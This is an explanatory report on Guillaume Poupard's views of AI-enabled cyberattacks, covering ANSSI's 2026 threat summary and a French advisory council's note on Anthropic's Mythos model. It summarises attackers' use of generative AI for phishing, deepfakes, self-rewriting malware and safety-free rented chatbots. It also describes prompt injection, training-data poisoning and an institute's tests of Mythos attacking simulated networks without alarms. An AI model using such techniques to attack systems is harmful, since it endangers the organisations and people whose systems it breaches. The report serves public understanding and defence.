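# Guillaume Poupard on AI-enabled cyber threats and automated attacks

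## Poupard's career and the view from the national agency, 2014 to 2022

Guillaume Poupard is a French engineer and cryptologist who headed France's national cybersecurity agency, the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI), from 2014 to 2022. He has talked about cybersecurity in parliament, at trade events and in the press for more than ten years. He has mentioned artificial intelligence since 2018, at first only in passing.

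Poupard earned his doctorate in cryptography in 2000 under Jacques Stern at the École normale supérieure in Paris, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* biography, and later ran the cryptography laboratory of the government directorate that became ANSSI in 2009. By July 2013, when the Assemblée nationale held its *Audition de l'ingénieur en chef de l'armement Guillaume Poupard* (2013), he was head of information-systems security at the Direction générale de l'armement, the state agency that procures France's weapons. The government put him in charge of ANSSI in March 2014.

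After ANSSI, Poupard joined Docaposte, the digital subsidiary of the French postal group. According to his Paris Peace Forum biography, he became deputy managing director in January 2023, with responsibilities including AI, cybersecurity and cloud computing. On 1 February 2026 he moved to the telecoms group Orange as chief trust officer. Orange said he would help speed up new offers in cybersecurity for households and businesses, and in cloud computing and AI. Since 2025 he has also co-chaired the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (the Council), the advisory body that published *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), a short note on AI and attacks.

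Docaposte and Orange both sell security services. This matters for anything Poupard has said since 2023, because a seller of protection gains both when customers worry about attacks and when they believe that protection works. At ANSSI he had nothing to sell, but he had an agency to defend and, in 2018, was asking for new legal powers. Poupard (2019), in *Le modèle français de cybersécurité*, acknowledges the criticism that defenders paint too bleak a picture to justify their existence. He answers that they warn about what could happen so that they won't have to describe it after it has happened.

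### Vulnerabilities, patches, phishing and automated attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, for example to read files without a password. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw. Anyone who compares the program before and after the patch can work out where the flaw was. A machine whose owner has not yet installed the patch may therefore be in more danger after the patch is published than before. Poupard adds a worse case, in which critical flaws get publicity before anyone has applied the patch.

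At a closed parliamentary hearing in 2021, Poupard gave an example of how slowly server owners react (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Guillaume Poupard*, 2021). Attackers had been quietly using flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server. Once the flaws became public, they rushed to hit as many victims as they could. ANSSI's tests found about 15,000 servers open to attack. The agency managed to warn a few thousand of the owners, and 3% of those replied.

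Patches can also carry an attack. At the same hearing, Poupard described how an attacker had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. The update was downloaded by 18,000 organisations, about a thousand of them in France. He called this kind of attack impossible to parry, since regular updating is one of the foundations of computer security.

Phishing messages pose as a trusted sender to trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. In his 2019 article, Poupard reported many such campaigns since 2018 against French local authorities and the health sector, which attackers had turned to as larger organisations strengthened their defences. Some attackers wanted personal data or a ransom, while others wanted to take over computers, either to mine cryptocurrency or to add them to a network they controlled remotely.

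In an automated attack, software carries out steps that a person would otherwise do by hand. The attack may or may not involve AI. For example, a short script that tries one known flaw on a million internet addresses is an automated attack that doesn't use AI.

### An agency that only defends

ANSSI protects, advises, detects attacks and helps victims, but it does not carry out attacks or gather intelligence. Poupard spent some time explaining this to the National Assembly's defence committee on 8 March 2018, because France's closest allies assign this work to intelligence services (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Guillaume Poupard*, 2018). His counterparts were the National Security Agency in the United States and GCHQ in Britain.

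He had two arguments for the French arrangement. The first was that victims trust an agency that has no interest in spying on them. The second, which he set out in 2019, was that an organisation responsible for both defence and attack will find it hard to give up a vulnerability by having it corrected, because it could use the flaw in an attack and the market price of vulnerabilities keeps rising. His introduction to *ANSSI* (2019), a special journal issue by Poupard, Lavoix and colleagues for the agency's tenth anniversary, puts the doctrine in the slogan "La meilleure défense c'est la défense" (the best defence is defence).

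The arrangement also limited what he could know. ANSSI saw attacks mostly from the victim's side, in about twenty serious espionage cases a year at the time of the 2018 hearing. Its experts could tell from the tools and methods whether two attacks were the work of the same group, but not which country the group worked for. Poupard told the deputies that Cyrillic characters in the code and Moscow working hours are clues, but that any attacker can type Cyrillic and work at night. Naming the attacker was a job for the intelligence services. Poupard's statements about what attackers need and spend are therefore partly inferred from what they leave behind, though ANSSI's auditors also gave him some insight because they test systems using attackers' methods.

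### The hearing of 8 March 2018

The committee was examining a multi-year military spending bill, and Poupard had come to defend its Article 19, on the detection of attacks. He told the deputies that detection was a weak spot, and that most victims did not know they were under attack or found out from the damage. The article would let telecommunications operators look for signs of attack in the traffic they carry, using technical markers such as the address of a website known to be a trap. It would also let ANSSI place a probe on a particular rented server when it suspected that an attacker was using it.

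Late in the hearing, the deputy Olivier Becht suggested that computing power would decide the contest between attackers and defenders in cyberspace. With quantum computers in mind, he asked whether the bill provided enough money for it. Poupard qualified this, replying that there was a "total asymmetry" in computing power between the two sides. He said defenders needed more and more of it, while attackers did not need any, "at least not yet", because an attack takes very simple means and costs almost nothing.

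Poupard said ANSSI was finishing a very large data centre to hold technical data, much of it from the probes it had installed in ministries. When experts identify a new threat, they want to know whether it was already there months earlier, unnoticed, so the agency has to keep terabytes of old records and be able to search them. An attacker needs only one working way in, while the defender has to sift through everything that passed through the network, nearly all of it harmless.

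Poupard had brought up AI earlier in the hearing, when the deputy Fabien Gouttefarde asked how ANSSI would choose between its own sensors and those of the operators. Poupard replied that the operators already held an enormous amount of information, which they collected to run their networks but did not allow themselves to search for traces of attack. He said this was truly "big data", so varied and plentiful that they would have to use artificial intelligence to search it in the future.

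Poupard said nothing more about AI that day and never connected it with the asymmetry, but the two answers fit together. If defenders have too much data of too many kinds for people to read, then a technology that sorts large amounts of mixed data is a tool for them. An attacker who can get in with simple means doesn't have that problem, so it would have been odd, given what Poupard said in 2018, to list AI among the weapons.

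Poupard offered no figures for the asymmetry, and "costs almost nothing" fits poorly with other things he has said. In the same hearing he described attackers as very agile and having considerable means. In 2021 he told the same committee that sabotage was fortunately rarer than crime or espionage, partly because such attacks are expensive. He also wrote in 2019 that the price of vulnerabilities was climbing, which implies that buyers were paying more for them. The claim is more convincing if limited to computing power, which Becht had asked about, and to ordinary crime. A state that prepares to shut down a power grid spends a great deal, mostly on skilled people and time.

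When Poupard said "at least not yet" ("du moins pas encore"), he left open the possibility that attackers might one day need computing power, but did not explain when or what for. The context gives little support for reading the phrase as a forecast of AI-driven attacks. He was answering a question about computing power and quantum machines, and he went straight on to codebreaking, which he described as mostly the business of the foreign intelligence service.

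### Dyn and Saint-Gobain

Two of the cases he described that day show how much damage attackers could do with automation alone.

One was the attack on Dyn, an American internet company. It was a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker takes control of many machines without their owners noticing and has them all send traffic to one target until it can no longer respond. The machines in this case were surveillance cameras. Dyn went down, and services such as Netflix went down with it for several hours. No group of people could have controlled that many cameras by hand, but simple software could. The attacker needed "no computing power" only in the sense that other people had bought the machines and were paying to run them.

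Poupard brought it up to argue that only telecommunications operators could stop such an attack, because it comes from too many devices to stop at the source and the victim is already overwhelmed. He wanted operators to be able to block attacks some day, but not yet. Blocking reopens the argument over net neutrality, the principle that operators treat all traffic alike, and he thought France was not ready for that argument.

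The other case was Saint-Gobain, the French building-materials group, which had part of its network in Ukraine. The country was under regular cyberattack, and the attacks sometimes "splashed" other victims. For fifteen days the company did not know where to deliver its products and could not take new orders. Poupard put the cost at 240 million euros of revenue and 80 million of net result, and remarked that 80 million was about ANSSI's budget. The malicious program, which he did not name that day, was NotPetya. It spread from machine to machine by itself, without anyone choosing each victim. In his 2019 article he described NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program of 2017, as attacks of unprecedented scale and harmfulness.

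Poupard was struck that Saint-Gobain did not even count as an operator of vital importance, the legal category for some 200 organisations, in fields such as energy and transport, that must follow security rules set by the state. He used the figures to argue against a public compensation fund, since a few cases like this would use up a billion euros. He declined to give a national total, telling the deputies that dizzying figures were circulating and that he could not confirm them.

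None of this needed AI. The program froze a multinational for two weeks more or less by accident, and any increase in the speed or scale of cyberattacks credited to AI has to be measured against that.

### Other remarks on AI, 2017 to 2022

Poupard sometimes sounded alarming in these years without mentioning AI. In a June 2017 interview with the Associated Press, he warned of a coming "permanent war" in cyberspace between states and criminal or extremist groups (Leicester, 2017, *France warns of risk of war in cyberspace*). Two years later he opened the Assises, the French security profession's yearly meeting in Monaco, by telling the audience that the country was not at war but not very far from it. EPITA's *Cybersécurité & innovations* (2019) summarises the speech, in which he also told the audience to stop frightening people because terror no longer worked.

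AI was a small part of that speech. Poupard announced a Campus Cyber, a shared site where companies, researchers and public services would work on AI among other subjects. He called detection the weakest point in the field, much as he had in 2018.

His most concrete remark on AI from the period is in the June 2019 anniversary issue, and it concerns attacks on AI systems. He listed machine learning among the technologies that would have to be secured, and gave the driverless car as an example. A slight alteration to a road sign, he wrote, could still easily fool the car's recognition system into taking a stop sign for a priority-road sign. GovInsider's *France warns of "poisoned data" threat*, an interview from the same year, describes how someone can change a system's behaviour by tampering with the data it learns from. Poupard told the magazine that the security of AI would become "a real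 topic in the future". The interview's example of an AI doctor that gives false advice is the journalist's.

In his 2018 and 2019 remarks, Poupard discusses AI as a tool for defenders or as a target, but does not describe attackers using it.

AI then disappears from Poupard's recorded remarks. In June 2021 Patricia Mirallès, the vice-chair presiding over that day's session of the defence committee, asked him what he expected from Artémis, which she described as an artificial intelligence programme of the defence ministry. His recorded answers cover ransomware, espionage, Huawei and cloud computing, but don't address her question. The closest he came was a plan for automated defence services, such as security audits, based on a British model. The only source for his last Assises speech as head of ANSSI is a one-page summary in EPITA's *Cybersécurité & innovations* (2022), which mentions regulation,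 prevention and trusted cloud services but not AI. A summary that short could easily have left out a remark. But speakers from the security companies SentinelOne and Darktrace did discuss AI at the same event, presenting it as the way to reduce false alarms and catch attackers sooner, which is close to the use Poupard had foreseen for the operators' data four years before.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Poupard's successor took over at ANSSI five weeks later.

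## Generative AI as a multiplier of attacks, 2023 to early 2026

The main source for Poupard's view of AI-enabled attacks in these years is a one-page interview about the digital risks facing local authorities. It appeared in April 2024, three months before the Paris Olympics, in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes edition of *Postéo*, La Poste's regional magazine. Poupard was then at Docaposte, which is part of the same group.

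He said that cybercrime concerned every local authority and that attacks would become more frequent because AI "makes it possible to multiply attacks by automating them" and the Games were putting France at the centre of the world's media attention. He added that "investing a little" could protect a local authority, which he called a reason for hope.

That one clause is all he says about AI in the interview. He gives no figures or examples and does not mention ChatGPT, phishing or deepfakes (video or sound that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person). He doesn't say "generative AI" either, although sixteen months after ChatGPT's release most readers would have assumed he meant it. The remark is still a change from 2018, when he talked about AI only as a way to search for traces of attacks.

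La Poste conducted the interview and ended by asking Poupard how Docaposte could help. He described the Cyber Pack, a new cybersecurity offer with a single contract and a single point of contact. The product's website address appears under the interview, and a diagram elsewhere in the issue presents the product. Another article in the issue cites a study in which 94% of local authorities felt threatened by cyberattacks in 2023. The study was by La Poste itself and the Banque des Territoires, a public bank that finances local projects.

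Saying that the threat is growing but can be handled on a small budget helps sell a product like the Cyber Pack, though it may also be true. The sales pitch did not depend on AI. In a signed statement in the June 2024 Cyber Pack brochure, Poupard told customers that computer crime had grown a great deal and concerned everyone, but he did not mention AI (Docaposte, 2024).

### Was it AI or the Games?

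Attacks were already increasing before the interview. Forum InCyber's *Ready for AI ?* (2024), a review of a European security conference held that year, reprints an estimate from the security company Orange Cyberdefense that the number of victims rose by 45% between 2022 and 2023. Anyone who extended that trend would have made the same forecast as Poupard without considering AI or the Olympics.

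If the Games had been the main cause, attacks should have fallen off afterwards. But the pressure did not ease, according to a review of the threat in 2025 on Vie publique, the French state's public information site. The Games are therefore a poor explanation for anything lasting, but AI is not necessarily the right one, because there are other candidates, such as international tension, which Poupard did not mention in the interview. The same review describes France preparing for a massive increase by 2030 in "hybrid" attacks, of which cyberattacks are a large part, at a time when its armed forces may be heavily engaged abroad.

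### Attempts and success rates

The number of people a phishing campaign catches is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate:

victims = attempts × success rate

Suppose a group sends 10,000 messages a month and one recipient in a thousand gives up a password. The table shows what happens if automation multiplies the messages by ten, if better writing triples the success rate, and if both happen. The figures are invented for illustration and not Poupard's.

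| Campaign | Messages | Success rate | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| More messages | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Better messages | 10,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| More and better messages | 100,000 | 0.3% | 300 |

Poupard's claim is about the number of attempts. He said that automation multiplies attacks, not that it makes each one more convincing.

If attempts rise tenfold, defenders have to cut the success rate by 90% to keep the number of victims from rising. Staff training that halved the success rate in the last row would still leave 150 victims, fifteen times as many as at the start.

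This fits best with "investing a little" if the attacker is working in bulk. Someone who goes after thousands of town halls can't spend long on any of them, so a modest obstacle may be enough to make that attacker move on. It would not stop someone who had picked out a particular town hall. Local authorities as a group may also benefit less than a single town does, because attackers could move from a town that buys protection to a neighbour that doesn't, just as they had moved on to local authorities from better-defended large organisations. He named no sum in the interview and did not define "protected".

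### What generative AI changes in phishing

Software could send messages in bulk long before generative AI, but a script sends everyone more or less the same text. That text suits few recipients, and mail filters can be trained to recognise it. A message written for one town hall works better, but somebody had to look up the town hall and write it. Attackers therefore had to choose between many attempts and a high success rate.

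Careful phishing already existed before generative AI. A reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, describes emails that copy the logos and visual style of real companies. Some are closely targeted, using information about the victim from public sources. Generative AI makes such emails easier to produce. Savignac (2024), in *Les risques de l'IA générative*, published by the industry association Hub France IA, explains that an attacker can now generate phishing emails in several languages that fit the targeted company's situation perfectly. An attacker who knows no French can write to a French mayor's office in good French, and can write a different email to the next office.

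The last row of the table is the one that generative AI makes easier to reach. Poupard's word "automating" describes this well if it includes the research and the writing. If he meant only sending more messages, AI adds little to what a script could already do.

The stakes are high because phishing is so common. A report on requests for help in 2024, also on Vie publique, ranks it the top threat for every category of user.

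Poupard's opinion was common in the profession in 2024. The heads of Forum InCyber wrote in their editorial for the review that attackers were using AI at every stage, from studying a target to automating the attack. A speaker at the opening session expected AI to make attacks more automated, numerous and sophisticated in the short term. Another speaker, more hopeful than Poupard, argued that AI would reverse the old rule that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. In his view, an attacker would have to stay hidden throughout, while the defender would need to notice the attack only once.

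According to a conference summary by So Digital (2025), AI could also help defenders by predicting the next step of an attack, much as a language model predicts the next word of a sentence. *Intelligence artificielle cybersécurité poisons et/ou remèdes* (2024), an article in the journal *Politique étrangère*, also states that AI may make phishing easier, but that it is too early to tell whether attack or defence will gain the advantage. Poupard's forecast of more frequent attacks does not settle this question, because attempts could increase while their success rate falls.

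### Checking the sender

Poupard advised local authorities to teach staff the basics, such as checking who sent an email before opening it or its attachment, and strengthening their passwords. He also advised elected officials to face the subject and ask themselves how secure their authority was, even though they are not experts. He referred readers to the public help site cybermalveillance.gouv.fr and, after an attack, to their regional response centre.

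Checking the sender is now more reliable than following the older advice to look for spelling mistakes, because good writing does not change the address a message came from. A clerk who receives a flawless email from "the prefecture" can still see that it came from an unknown domain. The health-sector digital agency ANS also puts unsolicited messages from unknown senders first in its list of warning signs.

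But checking the sender's name and address can fail, because the sender supplies both and an attacker can forge them. The receiving mail server can catch many forgeries by checking whether the sending machine had permission to use the domain, provided the domain's owner has published the necessary rules. This server check doesn't catch emails from a lookalike domain that the attacker has registered, with one letter changed. If the attacker has taken over a real account, the address is correct, so checking it wrongly passes the email. The attacker may also be able to reply within an existing conversation.

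ANSSI's threat summary *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) describes infostealers, malicious programs that collect the passwords saved in a victim's browser, however strong they are. Criminals used them to compromise more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023, then resold the accounts.

Deepfakes can also defeat a second check. In *Panorama de la cybercriminalité*, Billois (2024) describes an employee who suspected a scam because a message mentioned a secret transaction. He was reassured when he recognised his colleagues on a video call, but the attackers had generated them from publicly available video and sound. The employee had been suspicious, as the usual advice recommends, but he let the attackers choose how he verified the message. Calling a colleague back on a number he already had would have been safer.

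### ANSSI's threat summary of February 2026

Poupard's former agency published its summary on 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the interview. It documents attackers using generative AI at many points in an attack:

- **Studying targets and deceiving them.** Operators linked to Iran reportedly used Google's Gemini to research experts and organisations, and a group linked to China used generative AI to write phishing content. North Korea's Lazarus group created fake companies and employees on social networks. Deepfake services cost criminals a few tens of dollars.
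- **Writing malicious code.** One criminal group reportedly attacked a German company with a script written by a language model. Google also identified Promptflux, a program that asks Gemini to rewrite its entire source code every hour so that security software will not recognise it.
- **Sorting stolen data.** Ukraine's cyberdefence service said that Russian operators were using generative AI to search large amounts of stolen data for anything of interest.

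ANSSI took most of these cases from Google, Microsoft and other companies, and often reported them in the French conditional, which marks a statement as someone else's. Its own evidence is narrower. In several investigations, it found legitimate-looking websites, apparently AI-generated, that delivered malware or collected technical details about visitors.

Attackers use generative AI widely. Google counted at least twenty hacking operations linked to China that used Gemini in 2023 and 2024, along with ten linked to Iran, nine to North Korea and three to Russia. Criminals can also rent chatbots without safety limits, such as WormGPT, for about a hundred dollars a month. Part of Poupard's 2018 remark still holds, because attackers don't need their own computing power when they can rent someone else's.

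ANSSI said it knew of no AI-assisted cyberattack on a French target and had not itself identified any AI system able to run every stage of an attack alone.

The first of these statements is surprisingly broad. Taken literally, it would rule out even one AI-written phishing email to a French town hall, and it is hard to reconcile with the AI-generated websites, whose intended victims ANSSI does not identify. ANSSI may have meant only attacks that AI itself conducted, or only cases it could confirm. On any reading, it had no French case to support Poupard's claim.

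It is weak evidence against him, though. A well-written email contains nothing to show whether a person or a model wrote it, and the agency itself notes that attackers' progress is hard to judge from their attacks alone.

ANSSI was most sceptical about generative AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. It knew of no confirmed attack that used a previously unknown flaw discovered by generative AI. In one set of tests, researchers tried about fifty models and got a working attack program from only three, after many hours. Defenders made faster progress. In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW submitted hundreds of vulnerabilities to programmes that pay for such reports. Two months after the summary came out, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was strong at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and this part of ANSSI's assessment quickly became dated.

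The summary also covers attacks on AI systems themselves, a concern of Poupard's in 2019. ANSSI knew of no incident in which someone had tampered with a generative model's training data, but it cites research suggesting that 250 malicious documents could be enough, however large the training set.

### More attempts without full autonomy

ANSSI concluded that generative AI lets attackers work faster and therefore on a larger scale, which is close to what Poupard said in 2024. This can be true even though there has been no fully autonomous attack, because an attacker who saves time on one stage of an attack can attempt more attacks while still doing the other stages by hand.

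Suppose a criminal attacking a town hall needs eight hours to research the staff and write convincing messages, then two hours to use the stolen access. In a forty-hour week, the criminal can attack four town halls. If AI cuts the first eight hours to half an hour, each attack takes two and a half hours and the criminal can attack sixteen. The number of attempts quadruples even though AI carries out none of the attacks alone.

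Even if the research and writing took no time, the criminal could attack at most twenty town halls a week, because each would still need two hours of manual work. Full automation would remove that limit, and the number of attacks would then depend more on computing power and money than on the criminal's time. ANSSI considered it plausible that the most capable attackers would reach complete or nearly complete automation in the short or medium term. It expected AI to help attackers most against poorly secured systems, which is where the basic measures Poupard recommended would make the most difference.

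## The Council's April 2026 note on AI and cybersecurity

The next text connected with Poupard is a collective four-page note on AI and cybersecurity, published by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique in April 2026. The Council published it because reactions to Anthropic's Mythos model had ranged, in its words, "from panic to denial". The note cites a newspaper article of 17 April, so it came out in the second half of the month. The English version, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), is dated June but still describes the situation in April.

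The Council (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique) advises the government on digital technology and AI but has no power to impose anything, according to *The AI and Digital Council*, a page on its website. Its 17 members are two co-chairs, eight experts, four members of parliament and three representatives of other advisory bodies. They are unpaid and serve two-year terms. The Council calls itself independent, although it sits under the authority of the minister for AI and digital affairs. Besides Poupard and Anne Bouverot, its members include the AI researcher François Chollet and Sébastien Soriano, a former head of the French telecoms regulator. In its *Note d'intention*, the Council promised to draw up its work programme collegially.

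The note is unsigned. As co-chair, Poupard presumably accepted its main points, but nobody outside the Council can tell which sentences he wrote, if any. Some passages resemble his earlier statements. The Council says that machines are far better suited than people to searching huge amounts of technical data for signs of attack, which was Poupard's point about the operators' data in 2018. Its call not to panic recalls his 2019 speech in Monaco. These ideas were common in the profession by 2026, though, so the resemblance is weak evidence of authorship. Poupard does not appear to have presented or defended the note in any interview.

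### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks that were unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said the model had found nearly all of the flaws described in an accompanying technical post without human steering.

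Anthropic gave three examples. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

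Developers had already fixed these three flaws, so anyone could inspect them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which kept the flaw secret but would let the company prove later that it had known about it. This is a responsible way to handle unpatched flaws, but it meant that outsiders in April had to take much of the announcement on trust.

Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The Council got the details slightly wrong. It gave the total as 40, whereas Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the initial group at roughly 50, and it listed J.P. Morgan and Chase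 Bank as separate companies.

The Council was right that almost all the consortium's members were American. No European company belonged to it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it will put AI risks 'on the table'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse interview with Guillaume Princen, who handled Anthropic's relations with startups and tech firms from Paris. OpenAI responded on 14 April with GPT 5.4 Cyber, which the Council considered less capable than Mythos.

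### A balance that keeps moving

The Council begins with the history of the field. It says the balance between attack and defence is never stable, because for more than thirty years each side has responded to the other's advances. Defenders innovated in response to the explosion of computer viruses in the early 2000s, and attackers looked for ways around encryption as encrypted communications spread from the 1990s.

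This is true but incomplete. It is a fair answer to anyone who thinks one model will end computer security, but it offers less reassurance about the next year. Defenders responded to the viruses of the early 2000s only after the viruses had infected a great many machines, and the Council does not discuss how long such adjustments take or who pays for them in the meantime.

The note then uses a three-part division from ANSSI. First, AI systems are targets, open to ordinary attacks and to some new ones, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Second, defenders can use AI, especially for detection. Third, attackers can use it to automate their work, which makes them faster and more effective. Poupard had discussed only the first two in 2018 and 2019.

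The Council concludes from this that AI is "agnostic" about cybersecurity, meaning that it helps both sides, and that it is too early to say which will benefit more. The first claim is hard to dispute but doesn't settle much, because a technology can help both sides and still help one far more, or help attackers this year and defenders in five years. The Council's own argument about patches suggests something like this shift from attackers to defenders.

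### How more patches can mean more exposure

The Council says the pace at which people discover and correct vulnerabilities is certain to keep growing and may become completely unmanageable with current methods.

At first sight this is good news. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, software should gradually run out of them.

The trouble comes between the publication of a patch and its installation, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They still have to work out how to exploit it and find machines that run the old version, and the Council expects AI to speed up this work. For a given machine, the dangerous period is roughly:

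days exposed = days until the owner installs the patch − days until an attacker has a working exploit

Suppose an owner takes 30 days to install a patch and an attacker needs 20 days to build an exploit from it. The machine is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to 2 days, the machine is exposed for 28 days, although the owner is no slower than before and the software has one flaw fewer. (These figures are invented, as are the next ones.)

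A larger number of patches makes this worse, because the owner will then need more than 30 days. A team that can test and install 40 patches a month keeps up if software makers publish 40. If they publish 100, the backlog grows by 60 a month, and after half a year the team has 360 publicly known flaws still unpatched. Installing the most urgent patches first helps a lot, but the team has to judge correctly which ones are urgent.

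The Council says that many organisations are already overstretched and unable to keep their systems up to date. Campus Cyber (2026), in its paper on Mythos, compared the added strain on security teams to a pre-crisis. The Council considers the situation worse in industrial computing, where regular patching often does not exist. It does not explain why, but one familiar reason is that installing an update can mean stopping a production line. It also gives no figures, though Poupard's figures on the Exchange servers would have supported its argument.

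Early numbers support the prediction about pace. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that the organisations were also spending much more on searching for vulnerabilities, so the model's skill may explain only part of the rise, though security teams have to install the patches whatever the cause.

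The weak point in the argument is its assumption that AI speeds up attackers but not defenders' installation of patches. AI could also test, rank and install patches. This might shorten the dangerous period again where the delay comes from a shortage of staff, but it would help less in a factory that can only stop its machines twice a year.

### Human expertise, dependence and the power to evaluate

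The Council warns against doing without human experts "entirely and immediately". AI helps to write, correct and test software, but it also introduces new vulnerabilities, and other AI systems may not catch them in time. The number of new flaws could therefore grow along with the rate of discovery, which may weaken the hope that software will run out of them.

A case that Epoch AI describes shows what the human work can look like. Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and reported five problems. One was a real vulnerability of low severity and the other four were false alarms. Somebody who knew the program had to sort them out. (The maintainers nevertheless thought that there were few false alarms compared with what they were used to.)

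The Council describes a "sovereignty dilemma" between performance and autonomy. An organisation that wants the best tools may have to build its systems around a foreign supplier's model, which gives attackers more to target and makes it hard to switch suppliers. Employees add to the risk through "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. The Council thinks the dilemma is hardest for organisations whose work involves national sovereignty.

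The Council also worries that France knows less about advanced models than the United States, Britain or China. It praises the British AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, and Stanford's data science institute, which has turned to evaluating AI. The gap was visible in the note itself, where the Council had to quote the British on how capable Mythos was. In *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, a question to the economy minister, the French deputy Lemoine reported that Anthropic was negotiating with the European Commission over access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, on terms not yet settled.

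The Council tells organisations to apply the security basics (regular updates and strict access controls) now rather than wait for the most advanced models. It suggests that companies create a permanent function to find, assess and fix vulnerabilities autonomously. It also wants organisations to plan the governance and security of AI from the moment they adopt it, and to apply general rules such as those under NIS2, the EU directive that sets security obligations for important organisations. It asks for a European network of public and private evaluators around INESIA, France's national institute for the evaluation and security of AI.

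Of the recommendations, the permanent function best fits the patching problem because it covers fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. A bank can afford one, but it is hard to imagine one at the town halls to which Poupard recommended "investing a little" in 2024. For them, the useful recommendations are probably those on updates and access controls.

### The British test of Mythos

The Council writes that the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published on 13 April, tempered the collective excitement. According to the passage the Council quotes, Mythos "can exploit systems with weak security posture", which shows the importance of cybersecurity basics.

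The institute ran two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Such exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute had also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. Its results were still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text a model could process, so it would probably have completed more steps with a higher limit.

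The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial systems. The institute also cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

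The missing alarms affect how to read "3 of 10". If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and an attacker can start again after failing, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders, who may then prevent another. The same score could therefore mean that an unmonitored network is very likely to be breached while a monitored one has a fair chance of surviving. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

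The quotation is faithful to the institute's advice and to its finding about weakly defended systems, but the Council cut the sentence in the middle. The ellipsis replaces a warning that more models with these capabilities are likely. The Council also left out the institute's main result, that Mythos Preview was "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving fast. The British institute had found Mythos more capable than anything it had tested before, and had not yet tested it against a proper defence. Someone who read only the note would think the institute had found it less impressive than people feared.

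Even the part the Council kept is not very reassuring given its own remarks on patching. If many organisations cannot keep their systems up to date, then "systems with weak security posture" describes a large share of the systems in use.

Test results soon supported the omitted warning. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that a newer version of Mythos had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was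 a new trend or a single jump.

### Danger as advertising

The Council is most pointed about how AI companies market their models. It says they are competing to raise enormous sums, and that boasting about how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands is a clever way to advertise its performance, including to investors. The Council cites the earlier example of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI said in February 2019 was too dangerous to release and then, according to the Council, made public six months later. It regards inviting religious leaders to discuss the morality of AI as a similar trick, which suggests that the models are close to some kind of spirituality.

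The GPT-2 dates need correcting. OpenAI released a small version of the model with the announcement in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. "Six months" fits the August version, which was about half the size of the full one. "Too dangerous" is also stronger than OpenAI's wording. In a statement that the Council quotes in a footnote, the company said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications".

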